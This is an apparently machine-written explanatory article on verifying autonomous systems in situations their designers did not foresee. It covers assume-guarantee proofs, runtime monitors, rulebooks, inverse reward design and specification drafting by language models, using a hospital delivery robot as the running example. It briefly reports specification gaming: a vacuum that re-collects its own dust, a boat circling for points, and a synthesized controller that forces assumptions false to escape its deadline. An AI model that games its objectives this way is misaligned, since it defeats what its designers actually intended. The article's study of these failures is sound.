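# Designing and verifying autonomous systems for situations their designers did not anticipate

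## Why checking a system before deployment is not enough

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out for itself how to reach a goal people have given it. Examples include self-driving cars, inspection drones and software agents that trade on financial markets. A welding robot on an assembly line is usually not autonomous, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict everything it will do. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls such a machine automated instead. Engineers have traditionally shown that a system is safe before it goes into use, which requires them to know what it will meet there. They can know this for the welding robot, but nobody has a complete list of what a car will meet on public roads. Researchers have therefore developed methods that leave part of the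 checking until the system is in operation. How much engineers can postpone, and what they still have to settle first, remains in dispute.

### A delivery robot and its proof

For a robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards, design time is the period before the robot, or a new version of it, goes into service, and run time is the period when it is in service. At design time, the engineers write a specification, which states what the robot must and must not do and under which conditions. The specification contains properties, which are claims that are true or false of any given behaviour of the robot. One property might be that the robot always stops before anyone touches it.

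To reason about that property the engineers build a model, a simplified mathematical description of the robot and the corridor. Here the robot drives at speed *v*, takes a time *r* to react and brakes with deceleration *b*, while a person walks straight towards it at a speed of at most *w*. The robot needs *r* + *v*/*b* seconds to stop. In that time it covers *vr* + *v*²/2*b* metres, and the person covers at most *w*(*r* + *v*/*b*). So the property holds whenever the robot's sensor detects the person at a distance of at least

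*D* = *vr* + *v*²/2*b* + *w*(*r* + *v*/*b*).

Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and suppose people walk at up to 2 metres per second. Then *D* is 4 metres. A sensor that reliably detects people at 5 metres leaves a metre to spare.

The guarantee depends on conditions in the surroundings, called environment assumptions, such as the speed limit on people, the dry floor assumed in the value of *b*, and the clear view along 5 metres of corridor. Logicians write the result as *M* ⊨ *A* → *φ*, meaning that the property *φ* holds in every behaviour of the model *M* in which the assumptions *A* hold. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption/guarantee pattern as fundamental to many specifications. Engineers can establish such a result by model checking,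 in which a program exhaustively searches the states of a model, or by theorem proving, which derives the property by logical deduction.

Verification in this sense is much stronger than testing, because a proof covers all the behaviours of the model and a test samples only some of them. But the formula is an implication, so when *A* is false, it is true whatever the robot does. If a porter pushes a bed down the corridor at 3 metres per second, *A* is false and *D* becomes 5.5 metres, half a metre more than the sensor's range. The robot is still rolling when the bed reaches it, even though the proof contains no mistake.

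The other limit is that *M* is only a model of the robot. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers often have to verify a model of a complex system because they cannot verify the system itself. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris. Some of its requirements had looked satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical testbed exposed hardware limitations that affected them.

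### Three kinds of unanticipated situation

Better modelling would help with the bed, and a careful team would probably have thought of it. But *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020), which discusses self-driving cars and hospital delivery robots, argues that even a careful team can't think of everything. People will invent new objects after the robot enters service. Developers set unlikely events aside to save time and money, and customers put the robot in places the developers have never seen. Attackers look for whatever the developers overlooked. Even among familiar events, the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) cites an analysis that found 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. If any of these could occur together, there would be 15,400 pairs and 893,200 triples to examine.

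An unanticipated situation is a state of the system and its surroundings that no design-time model, test or requirement covered. There are three kinds, which differ in how much of the engineers' work still applies.

The fast bed is an *out-of-range value*. The model has a variable for the speed of an approaching object, but the bed is moving faster than the limit the engineers assumed.

A *new combination* can arise from familiar conditions. Suppose the engineers also checked wet floors, on which the robot brakes half as hard, and assumed that people on wet floors walk at no more than 1.2 metres per second. *D* is then 4.5 metres, still within the sensor's range. The engineers have checked brisk walkers and wet floors, but not the two together. If a nurse hurries across a wet floor at 2 metres per second, *D* rises to 6.5 metres, which exceeds the sensor's range, so the guarantee no longer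 holds.

Now suppose that the liquid on the floor is infectious. The robot rolls through it and carries it on its wheels into the next ward. The model has variables for position, speed and braking but none for contamination, so contamination is an *unrepresentable thing*. The property about standing still before contact remains true throughout. Leahy and colleagues make the general point that engineers cannot model aspects of an environment they don't know about, and must rely instead on expectations about what could happen.

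### Sifakis's case against settling everything in advance

Joseph Sifakis, one of the founders of model checking, has argued that no amount of diligence at design time will close this gap. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) starts from the standards for critical systems, which require manufacturers to establish a product's trustworthiness fully at design time and forbid them to modify it afterwards. In aviation, certification covers an aircraft's hardware as well as its software, so aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated fifty years of production. In Sifakis's view, Tesla's monthly software updates to its cars breach the same rules.

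The standards require evidence that the system can cope with any type of critical mishap. For aircraft, the target is about one failure in a billion hours. Development costs can rise exponentially with the reliability required, so the approach works only for fairly small systems (Sifakis mentions some hundreds of thousands of lines of code). To make it workable, designers build a countermeasure for each danger the system can handle and leave the rest to a human operator. An autonomous system has no such operator, and designers cannot list the dangers of an open environment in advance. Sifakis concludes that engineers should give up trying to guarantee trustworthiness at design time.

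What he would put in its place is a weaker notion of correctness. He divides the states of a system into trustworthy and non-trustworthy ones, and divides the non-trustworthy ones again into fatal states, from which no recovery is possible, and non-fatal states, which the system can detect early enough to return to safety. *Correctness at design time* is the ideal case in which engineers have proved every possible state trustworthy. *Partial correctness* allows non-fatal states as well, provided that timely recovery from them is assured. (In the theory of programming the same phrase means something else, that a program gives the right answer if it stops at all.)

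The fast bed shows why the robot must detect a hazard early enough. When the bed is 8 metres away, the robot is in a non-fatal state, since it needs only 5.5 metres. But its own sensor doesn't detect the bed until it is 5 metres away, when the state is already fatal. A link to the hospital's corridor cameras would solve this, and Marron and colleagues recommend that kind of extended view. However, engineers would first have to install the link and calculate which states are recoverable.

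To achieve partial correctness, Sifakis proposes a method he calls knowledge-based design. Design-time knowledge consists of properties that engineers have established by analysis or by construction. Run-time knowledge comes from learning and from monitoring the system in operation. A repository holds both. Below it, a management layer uses a predictive model of the system to choose objectives and plan how to reach them. A bottom layer executes the plans using basic mechanisms that the engineers have shown to be correct at design time. At every design stage, the engineers record which properties they have guaranteed and which they have left to be monitored and enforced at run time. Sifakis counts a system as correct if the two kinds of knowledge together are enough to infer that it meets its requirements.

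The formula for the delivery robot's *D* is known at design time. Suppose the robot measures its own braking and finds that it has halved. With walkers still moving at up to 2 metres per second, the formula now gives a safe speed of about three quarters of a metre per second. The robot slows to that speed, *D* drops just below 5 metres, and the guarantee holds again, even though nobody had examined this combination.

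This calculation uses a toy example, and Sifakis's architecture is only a sketch. He leaves open how to balance the two kinds of knowledge and how to plan within hard time limits, where "a crude and fast response is often better than a refined and slow one".

### Which parts to model and which to learn

The calculation also relied on the robot being able to pick out a person in a camera image. In practice a neural network does this, and engineers train it on examples, without a written requirement that defines what a person looks like. *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2021) contrasts model-based design, where the designer supplies a thorough description of the problem and the required behaviour, with data-driven design, where the behaviour comes from observations. A rule such as "brake if a stationary obstacle is ahead and the stopping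 time is less than one second" translates directly into model-based components. It isn't at all clear how to build that rule into a network that has learned from examples to avoid collisions.

Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid design in which neural networks handle perception and model-based components decide what to do. They argue that model-based engineering alone cannot cope with the complexity of an autonomous system's surroundings, and that there is no rigorous way to validate a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. Short-term goals like avoiding a collision suit the hybrid design well, because engineers can state them formally and meet them with established control theory.

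For such a system, the two authors propose "relative verification", in which engineers verify the conventional components on the assumption that the learned ones are correct. In the formula, this adds the network's correctness to *A*. They concede that someone must first define what correctness means for a network, presumably in terms of probability. If the network misses one person in ten thousand, the robot has no guarantee in that encounter, even if the braking proof is sound. They see simulation and testing as the only feasible way to validate the system as a whole.

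*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this weak link explicit in machines that contain large general-purpose networks, such as language models. The networks would pass the decision logic an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations. A contract would state the conditions under which a network's output should be reliable, and outside those conditions the component would have to report "unknown" instead of guessing. The paper is a research agenda, and one problem it leaves open is how faithful such descriptions can be.

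### What has to exist beforehand

Even with all of this in place, the robot mishandles the infectious spill. The network recognises a wet floor, and the robot measures its braking, computes a lower speed and drives through the liquid. Every check succeeds because none of them covers infection. The same procedure worked on the merely wet floor because the designers had already specified the property and the four quantities, and only the values were new. A system can verify a situation that its designers did not foresee only if they specified beforehand the property to check and a way of describing the situation that is relevant to that property.

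One response, suggested by Marron and colleagues, is to fix both at a more general level, using abstract rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify which sensor readings count as not understood and what slowing down means for a given machine (a lower speed for a car on a highway, an immediate stop for a vehicle on a factory floor). This rule covers more situations than the braking formula because nobody has to specify the strange thing in advance. However, it still depends on a definition of what counts as strange, and it would miss the spill because the robot classifies it as an ordinary wet floor. The specification is also incomplete, since it contains no requirement about contamination that the robot could violate.

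Engineers have good reason to prove as much as possible before a system is used, because so much has to be ready in advance. Leahy and colleagues call it imperative that engineers be able to verify autonomous systems before these reach daily life, "not after". They note that collecting accident statistics in the field would mean running unverified systems for a long time. Despite his attack on the standards, Sifakis also prefers that engineers establish predictable critical properties at design time. He reserves detection at run time for properties that involve a high degree of uncertainty.

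The main disagreement is about that uncertain remainder. A cautious engineer can shrink it by restricting the system to its operational design domain, the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which it was built. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within such limits. This policy is sensible for a hospital robot, but the robot must still detect when it has left its domain, which is also a check at run time.

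Several runtime methods would be useless without earlier proofs. In an arrangement Sifakis and Harel describe, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted one when something goes wrong. Engineers must build the trusted parts from models, validate them beforehand, and know the dynamics well enough for the switch to come in time. Runtime enforcement, which blocks or alters unsafe actions, needs constraints verified in advance. Online verification, which proves during operation that a property holds for all modelled futures of the present situation, needs a validated model of motion and a checking procedure that engineers have reason to trust.

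A runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with a stated property or assumption, depends least on prior proof, because it can flag a violation in a system about which nobody has proved anything. But a monitor that detects weakening brakes, an example from Leahy and colleagues, cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. The process that chooses a response to the alarm therefore needs its own justification.

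So the runtime methods still use design-time proof, but apply it to smaller objects, such as a braking model or a fallback controller. That seems a reasonable trade because, according to Harel and Marron, even the best formal methods succeed only on single components or greatly simplified models of a whole system.

### The order in which the runtime parts act

In a self-driving car, one control cycle lasts roughly a tenth of a second. First, perception updates the description of the surroundings. Runtime monitors compare that description with the environment assumptions, and a separate test estimates whether the situation is new. The planner then proposes a manoeuvre, and online verification tries to prove it safe. If the proof succeeds in time, the system carries out the manoeuvre. Otherwise it switches to its fallback, a simpler behaviour kept ready for this case. Few systems contain all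 of these parts, and designs differ in how they combine them.

Other work takes hours or months. Engineers, or in some designs the system itself, correct the model and recompute the guarantees that depended on it. They may also have to change the specification and then the assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) treats these revisions as a separate stage, "evolution-time", and proposes a framework in which the assurance case changes along with the system. Only this slower work helps with the infectious spill, because somebody has to notice the infection on the next ward, trace it to the robot's wheels and add contamination to the model.

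## Specifications that are silent, conflicting or wrong

The delivery robot spread an infection without violating its specification. Proofs, monitors and fallbacks all check behaviour against written requirements, so they don't catch faults in the requirements themselves. These faults take four forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The spill is an example of *silence*. The specification has no requirement that separates good behaviour from bad in that case, so it permits any behaviour. A formal traffic code that omits right of way has the same gap at every junction.

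In a *conflict*, no available behaviour meets every requirement. Suppose the robot must stay a metre away from people and must also deliver a heart drug within ten minutes. It can usually do both, but when visitors fill the corridor it has to break one requirement. Similarly, the safest policy for a self-driving car in a crowded market square is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, but the car might then wait for hours.

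A requirement can also be a *poor proxy* for what people wanted. The hospital wants nurses to have medicines quickly, so the engineers write a requirement for when the robot must reach the ward. A robot that leaves the medicines outside a locked door at night meets that requirement. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites the examples of a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to collect it again and a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of finishing the race.

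Finally, a specification may contain an *undefined term*, a word for which nobody has agreed a test. If the robot must never touch an obstacle, someone has to decide whether a curtain across a doorway or a trailing drip tube counts as one. Two careful engineers could program different tests, and the same robot would pass one and fail the other. Traffic law is full of such words because legislators wrote it for people. Rule 163 of the UK's Highway Code says to move back to the left as soon as possible after overtaking "but do not cut in". A programmer would have to turn "cut in" into a distance, which would depend on the speed of the car behind. The Code also says not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, and no program can evaluate that without predicting what the other driver would otherwise have done.

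### What a guarantee is worth when its assumption fails

The robot's braking proof has the assume-guarantee form, "if assumption *A* holds, then guarantee *G* holds". The truth table of that implication has four rows.

| *A*: nothing approaches faster than 2 m/s | *G*: robot at rest before contact | *A* → *G* |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | satisfied |
| true | false | violated |
| false | true | satisfied |
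| false | false | satisfied |

The robot can violate the specification only in the second row. With the fast bed in the corridor, the robot would comply even if it accelerated into the bed. Logicians call this trivial or vacuous satisfaction. A verified system may therefore do anything when an assumption fails, which happens in many of the cases that nobody foresaw.

If engineers read the implication over a whole day of operation, *A* means that nothing exceeds the limit all day, and *G* means that the robot never makes contact while moving. Even a robot that runs into a visitor in the morning satisfies *A* → *G* if a bed exceeds the limit in the afternoon.

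This matters most in controller synthesis, in which an algorithm computes a controller from the specification. The algorithm accepts any controller that makes the formula true, and *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) warns that a system may do this by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions, which makes *A* false. For example, the robot might have to reach the ward within ten minutes on the assumption that porters move parked beds within five. If it parks so that no porter can reach the bed, the assumption fails and the deadline no longer applies. The paper proposes further goals for synthesis, such as that a system should help the environment to fulfil the assumptions where it can. Traditional synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time, meets only the goal of being correct whenever the assumptions hold.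 *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) takes the more modest approach of computing the positions from which a system could falsify its own assumptions, so that a designer can inspect them.

Omitting assumptions about the environment can make a specification impossible to satisfy. Given only the requirement that a robot must never hit a wall, a synthesis algorithm considers the worst case, in which walls move and hit the robot, and reports that no controller exists. Such a specification is called unrealizable. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, name incomplete assumptions as a common cause and give an algorithm that computes the missing ones. It treats the problem as a game between system and environment. It first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible, then requires some of the remaining moves to happen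 often enough. They want the assumption to be as weak as possible because the guarantee is vacuous in every situation it excludes. The algorithm can find an assumption that makes a controller possible, but someone else has to establish whether walls in fact stay still. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) presents a method that repairs some assumptions while the robot operates.

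### Marking behaviour as undecided

An ordinary state diagram of a robot shows each action as possible or impossible. Engineers who have not yet decided about an action must still draw it or leave it out, and readers cannot tell afterwards whether the choice was deliberate. A modal transition system is a partial model that distinguishes decided from undecided behaviour. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) explains that *must* transitions represent required behaviour, *may* transitions represent allowed behaviour, and absent transitions represent forbidden behaviour. Every must transition is also a may transition, so the undecided behaviour consists of the may transitions that are not must transitions.

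When the delivery robot is in front of a closed ward door, the engineers require it to be able to call a nurse, forbid it to push the door, and have not decided whether it may ring the bell. They draw a must transition for the call, a may transition for the bell and no transition for pushing the door. Later they *refine* the model by deleting the bell transition, because patients are asleep at night, or by making it a must transition. A model *Q* refines a model *P* if *Q* keeps every must transition of *P*, every may transition of *Q* has a counterpart in *P*, and the same conditions hold for the states that matching transitions lead to. Refinement can settle what was open, but it cannot drop a requirement or permit something forbidden.

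Engineers can verify such a model before they have settled everything. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) sets out the logic. A claim about everything that can follow an action has to hold along all the may transitions, because refinement could keep any of them. A claim that some action is available needs a must transition, because refinement could remove a may transition. Anything proved this way holds in every later refinement. At the ward door, engineers can already prove that "the robot can always call a nurse". They cannot yet prove or disprove that "the robot can ring the bell", because that depends on a decision nobody has made.

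That helps only with gaps the engineers know about. The robot's diagram already includes driving forward but has no separate state for a contaminated floor, so one transition covers both clean water and infected fluid. The designers must still list the states and actions, and the theory assumes that they settle the open ones by refinement before the system runs. *Refinement for Transition Systems with Responses* (2012) observes that this side-steps the problem of behaviour left under-specified at run time. If the designers have not settled whether the robot should use the bell, it needs some other rule for choosing when it reaches the door.

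### Ranking the rules

Partial models do not help in the crowded corridor, where the requirements are all definite but cannot all be met. A conventional planner searches for a strategy that satisfies every requirement and reports failure if there is none. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) proposes that the system keep the most important rules and temporarily break less important ones. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applies the idea to a car's trajectories. Among the trajectories that reach the goal, the algorithm finds those that break the safety rules least, then picks the one that minimizes a cost function.

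In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general way of writing specifications, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function *r* that gives each possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*) ≥ 0, the degree to which *x* violates the rule. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse than *y*, *x* does better on some higher-ranked rule.

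Their simplest example has two rules, with "do not collide" ranked above "do not cross the double line". A car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle (trajectory *a*), or swerve across the line and hit nothing (trajectory *b*).

| | Collision (higher) | Double line (lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory *a* | 1 | 0 |
| Trajectory *b* | 0 | 1 |

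Trajectory *b* violates the line rule more but the higher rule less, so the car swerves. With a weighted sum of violations, enough small infractions could outweigh a collision, which a strict ranking never allows. However, a strict ranking also means that a small improvement on a higher rule justifies any amount of violation of lower ones. If keeping a set clearance from a parked car outranks keeping to the lane, the car will leave its lane to gain the last centimetre of clearance.

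Under a rulebook, no situation counts as infeasible. The planner has to choose the least bad outcome even when every outcome is terrible, so it matters how the violation of each rule is measured. If a speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, then once a car has to exceed the limit for a moment, slowing down again does not improve its score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit and, for collisions with people, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

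They tested the effect of rankings on a converted Renault Zoe whose planner received false reports of two vehicles. The vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead and approached at 1 metre per second, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. It needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and lowered the speed of impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions for which the car was at fault as worse than others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, which was a harder collision but not the car's fault. That ranking may be objectionable, but a regulator can challenge it because it is written down.

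A rulebook can lack a priority between two rules, or it can lack a rule altogether, which is more dangerous. A missing priority makes some outcomes incomparable. For example, if clearance and lane keeping are unranked, a car may either pass a parked vehicle closely within its lane or cross the lane boundary to give it more room. This freedom is intentional, and a manufacturer can remove it later by adding a priority. A missing rule can make outcomes equivalent, because two outcomes are provably equivalent exactly when they score the same on every rule. If no rule covers contamination, outcomes that differ only in whether a ward is clean or infected are equivalent, and a preference for short routes sends the robot through the spill.

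Adding a rule about infection afterwards is difficult because it belongs near the top of the ranking. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule at the bottom preserves every strict preference the rulebook already expressed. They offer no such assurance for a rule inserted higher up, and call adding rules a potentially destructive operation. The engineers would have to check again how the new rule interacts with every rule below it.

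The designer must therefore supply the rules, their measures and their order, along with a model that predicts the outcome of each trajectory. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area. The authors estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion, but argue that public debate and regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Planning research still assumes that such an order is available, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

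It helps to know how badly requirements conflict before ranking them. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) studies a home robot that should move slowly around a person with memory loss but also serve that person quickly. Six speed limits and ten time limits give 60 specifications, from the strictest (lowest speed limit and shortest time limit) to the most relaxed. For each one, a probabilistic model checker computes how likely the robot is to complete its task if it always takes the best available action. The designer can then find the strictest specifications that reach, for example, a 90 per cent chance of success. These probabilities come from a model in which the person wanders at random over a small grid. Engineers must encode all uncertain behaviour in that model beforehand, so the method can show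 how a known conflict affects the chance of success but cannot reveal hazards missing from the model.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

Ranking rules assumes that each rule correctly states what its designer wanted, so a poor proxy does more damage at the top of a rulebook than at the bottom. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop this assumption for the reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour and that the robot tries to maximise. They propose that the robot treat the formula as evidence about what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

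In their running example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly across dirt paths and grass lawns, keeping off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and it behaves well. Then it encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward formula contains no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises the formula literally may drive straight in. A formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her leaving the penalty out is no evidence against including it.

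*Inverse reward design* makes this inference precise. Let *u* be the weights that Alice wrote for the features of a route, such as the number of grass squares, and let *w* be the weights she really intended. The model assumes that

*P*(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(*β* · E[*w* · *φ*(*ξ*)]),

where *φ*(*ξ*) lists the features of a route *ξ*, and the average E runs over the routes that a robot following *u* would take on the training maps. In words, Alice probably wrote weights that lead to good results, by her true standards, in the places she was thinking of. The constant *β* expresses how good she is at this. Bayes' rule turns the formula round and gives a probability for each possible *w*, given the *u* she wrote. No training route contains lava, so the lava weight drops out of the calculation, and the robot's uncertainty about lava stays as wide as it was at the start.

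How the robot acts on this uncertainty is a separate choice. Suppose the weight for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a detour loses the robot 2 points. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected score drives through the lava to save the 2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples plausible weights and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. It then takes the detour, because the weight for lava might be −10.

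They tried this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. When the robot had a feature that marked lava, the method avoided both the lava and squares that only one of two sensors registered as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no such feature and received 50 raw measurements per square. The method still largely avoided the lava if Alice's reward was a direct function of the measurements. If a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

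The delivery robot is in that last position. Its network labels the spill "wet floor", which discards any information that might have distinguished the liquid from water. Inverse reward design can make the robot cautious where its specification is silent, but only if the unfamiliar thing still looks unfamiliar in the data from which the robot infers its objective.

The designer still has to choose a range of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one, though this work is less visible than writing a rulebook. *Inverse Reward Design* considered only weighted sums, and it notes that probably none of these would fit if the robot knew terrain only by its red, green and blue values. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes a prior distribution over true rewards. Worst-case planning needs a reference point as well. If standing still counts as neutral, the robot tends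 to stay put whenever it is very uncertain. Using the features of the training routes as the reference point worked best in the experiments, but the authors expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The robot would also steer around good surprises, such as a pot of gold, so they suggest that it ask its designer follow-up questions.

### Rozier's bottleneck

Partial models, rulebooks and inverse reward design all leave people with a good deal to write. In *Specification*, the text of an invited talk from 2016, Rozier argues that specification has become the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Her figures come from two studies of automated air traffic control. In the first, the team spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for model checking, which then took the computer under 10 hours. In the follow-on study, the team spent more than 1,000 person-hours preparing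 for 1,620 automated checks of about five minutes each, or some 135 hours of computing. The inputs included models of the system as well as the requirements, so the figures do not show how long specification alone took. Rozier expects synthesis eventually to take over some of the modelling, because it derives the system from the requirements, but it would still need those requirements as input.

She reports that teams at NASA have designed some critical systems without ever having formal requirements, and that some teams define requirements only when testing begins. Existing documents often mix what the system is, what it should do and why it complies with the rules, sometimes within one sentence. Machine learning adds cases in which nobody can state the requirement. A program that reads medical scans typically learns from radiologists' verdicts, without an account of how the radiologists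 reached them, and it may match those verdicts by using irrelevant details of the images.

Rozier describes four automatic checks, which catch some defects much better than others. *Satisfiability* checking tests whether any behaviour could meet all the requirements, which exposes contradictions. *Realizability* checking tests whether some system could meet them whatever the environment does. It would expose the conflict in the crowded corridor, though for LTL it can require an enormous amount of computation. *Vacuity* checking detects requirements that hold trivially, such as a rule about fire alarms in a model where no alarm ever sounds. *Coverage* checking identifies parts of the system that no requirement touches, so it can find some omissions, but only those concerning things already in the model. None of these checks compares the specification with what people wanted, so a poor proxy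 passes them all, as does an undefined term once a programmer has picked a test for it.

### Foundation models as drafters

Large language models could help relieve the bottleneck because they can read regulations and manuals and write formulas. Programs that extracted formal requirements from English already existed when Rozier gave her talk. She said they were highly automated, but that it was hard to measure whether their results were correct, complete and close to what the designers intended.

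Zheng and colleagues apply this idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include language models. They point out that an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment. A foundation model could propose candidate requirements, look for missing assumptions and flag inconsistencies. Engineers would treat its output as a hypothesis until separate tools had checked the grammar, the variable types and whether all the formulas could be satisfied together, and until they had traced each formula to its source and compared it with the system's observed behaviour. If a check failed, the counterexample would go back to the model for another attempt. Each formula would carry a record of its source, its assumptions and how far it had been validated.

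One of Zheng and colleagues' examples is TARGET, a tool that tests self-driving software. A foundation model translates traffic rules into a small special-purpose language, a validator checks the result against the language's definition, and conventional algorithms turn it into simulated driving scenarios. Another tool, SAFE, does something similar with accident reports and sketches of the road. Zheng and colleagues say the intermediate language makes TARGET's output more accurate, but they give no figure for the improvement, and their agenda reports no measured error rate for any translation from text into formal requirements. It therefore leaves open how often the drafts are right, which matters because the automatic checks catch only some kinds of error.

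Suppose the source text reads "the robot stands still while a person is near". The correct formula is □(*near* → *still*), where □ means "always". A language model might draft □(*near* → (*still* U ¬*near*)), where U means "until". This requires the robot to stand still whenever a person is near, until the person has gone. In LTL it also requires the person to go eventually, which the robot cannot ensure, so a realizability check rejects the draft. Another plausible draft is □(*near* → ◇*still*), where ◇ means "eventually". It is grammatical, satisfiable and realizable, but it allows the robot to run into the person and stop afterwards. To find that mistake, somebody has to examine a run in which the robot stops too late and notice that the formula accepts it.

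The checks in this example catch the draft that is too strict but pass the one that is too weak, which is the more dangerous error in a safety requirement. This suggests that reviewers should spend their time on the behaviours a draft permits. They must still decide how many metres "near" means. The same difficulty arises when language models write rules for software agents.

A foundation model might still identify the hazard in the infectious spill, which the other methods cannot do. Hospitals have written procedures for body fluids on floors, and a model trained on them could well produce a rule that the robot must avoid such fluids. But the robot's network has only the label "wet floor", so it could not distinguish these fluids from water. The engineers could retrain the network to tell liquids apart, if the difference is visible to the camera, or they could make the robot avoid every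 wet floor and accept late deliveries after the floors are cleaned.

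## Monitoring whether the designers' assumptions still hold

The delivery robot's braking proof assumes that nothing approaches faster than 2 metres per second. The engineers cannot enforce that limit in a hospital corridor, but they can make the robot check it. A runtime monitor compares each approaching object's measured speed with the limit and raises an alarm if the object exceeds it, so that the robot can stop relying on the proof. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world. A monitor detects only the parts of this gap that somebody has expressed as checkable conditions, and some conditions are much harder to check than others.

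### From a formula to three verdicts

A monitor works from an incomplete record because the robot is still running. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats an execution as an infinite sequence of steps, each listing the basic statements true at that moment. The monitor reads the steps one by one and outputs *true* if every possible continuation satisfies the property being checked, *false* if none does, and "?" (not yet known) otherwise.

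Suppose the robot must not enter a ward until a nurse has confirmed the delivery. In LTL this is ¬*enter* U *confirm*, which also requires the nurse to confirm eventually. A short run looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot waits at the door | ? |
| 2 | The robot still waits | ? |
| 3 | The nurse confirms | true |
| 4 | The robot enters | true |

If the robot had entered at step 3 without a confirmation, the verdict would have been *false*. Either verdict is permanent because it holds however the run continues.

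The monitor for this rule is a machine with three states, one for each verdict. To build a monitor from any LTL formula, a program constructs two automata. One recognises the observations after which the property is certain to hold, and the other recognises those after which it is certain to fail. The monitor runs both side by side and outputs "?" until one of them accepts. The program does the heavy computation at design time, so at run time the monitor only has to update its state at each step.

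The braking assumption has the form □(*speed* ≤ 2). Its monitor can output *false* as soon as a bed exceeds that speed, but it can never output *true*, because a later bed might still exceed it. A month without alarms therefore doesn't confirm that the assumption will hold the next day.

### Properties that no finite observation can settle

Now take the assumption that the corridor becomes clear again and again, written □◇*clear*. However long the robot watches, what it has seen is compatible with a future in which the corridor keeps clearing and with one in which it never clears again. The monitor outputs "?" for ever. Bollig calls a property monitorable if, after every finite observation, some further observation would produce a definite verdict. This table applies the definition to five common forms:

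| Property | Example | Verdicts it can reach | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| □*p* | Nothing ever exceeds the speed limit | false | yes |
| ◇*p* | The robot reaches the ward at some point | true | yes |
| *p* U *r* | The robot stays outside until a nurse confirms | true, false | yes |
| □◇*p* | The corridor clears again and again | none | no |
| ◇□*p* | From some moment on, the corridor stays clear | none | no |

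Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. If the nurse never comes and the robot waits at the door forever, the run violates the rule, but the monitor never reports the violation.

The method of Chatterjee and colleagues computes assumptions about the environment. These can require that certain moves happen often enough, for example that porters keep moving parked beds. A synthesis algorithm can use that assumption, but no monitor can detect a violation, because the assumption sets no deadline. Engineers can make it checkable by adding one. If porters must move every parked bed within five minutes, the monitor can output *false* once a bed has stayed parked for longer than that.

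### A robot that checks the assumed speed of obstacles

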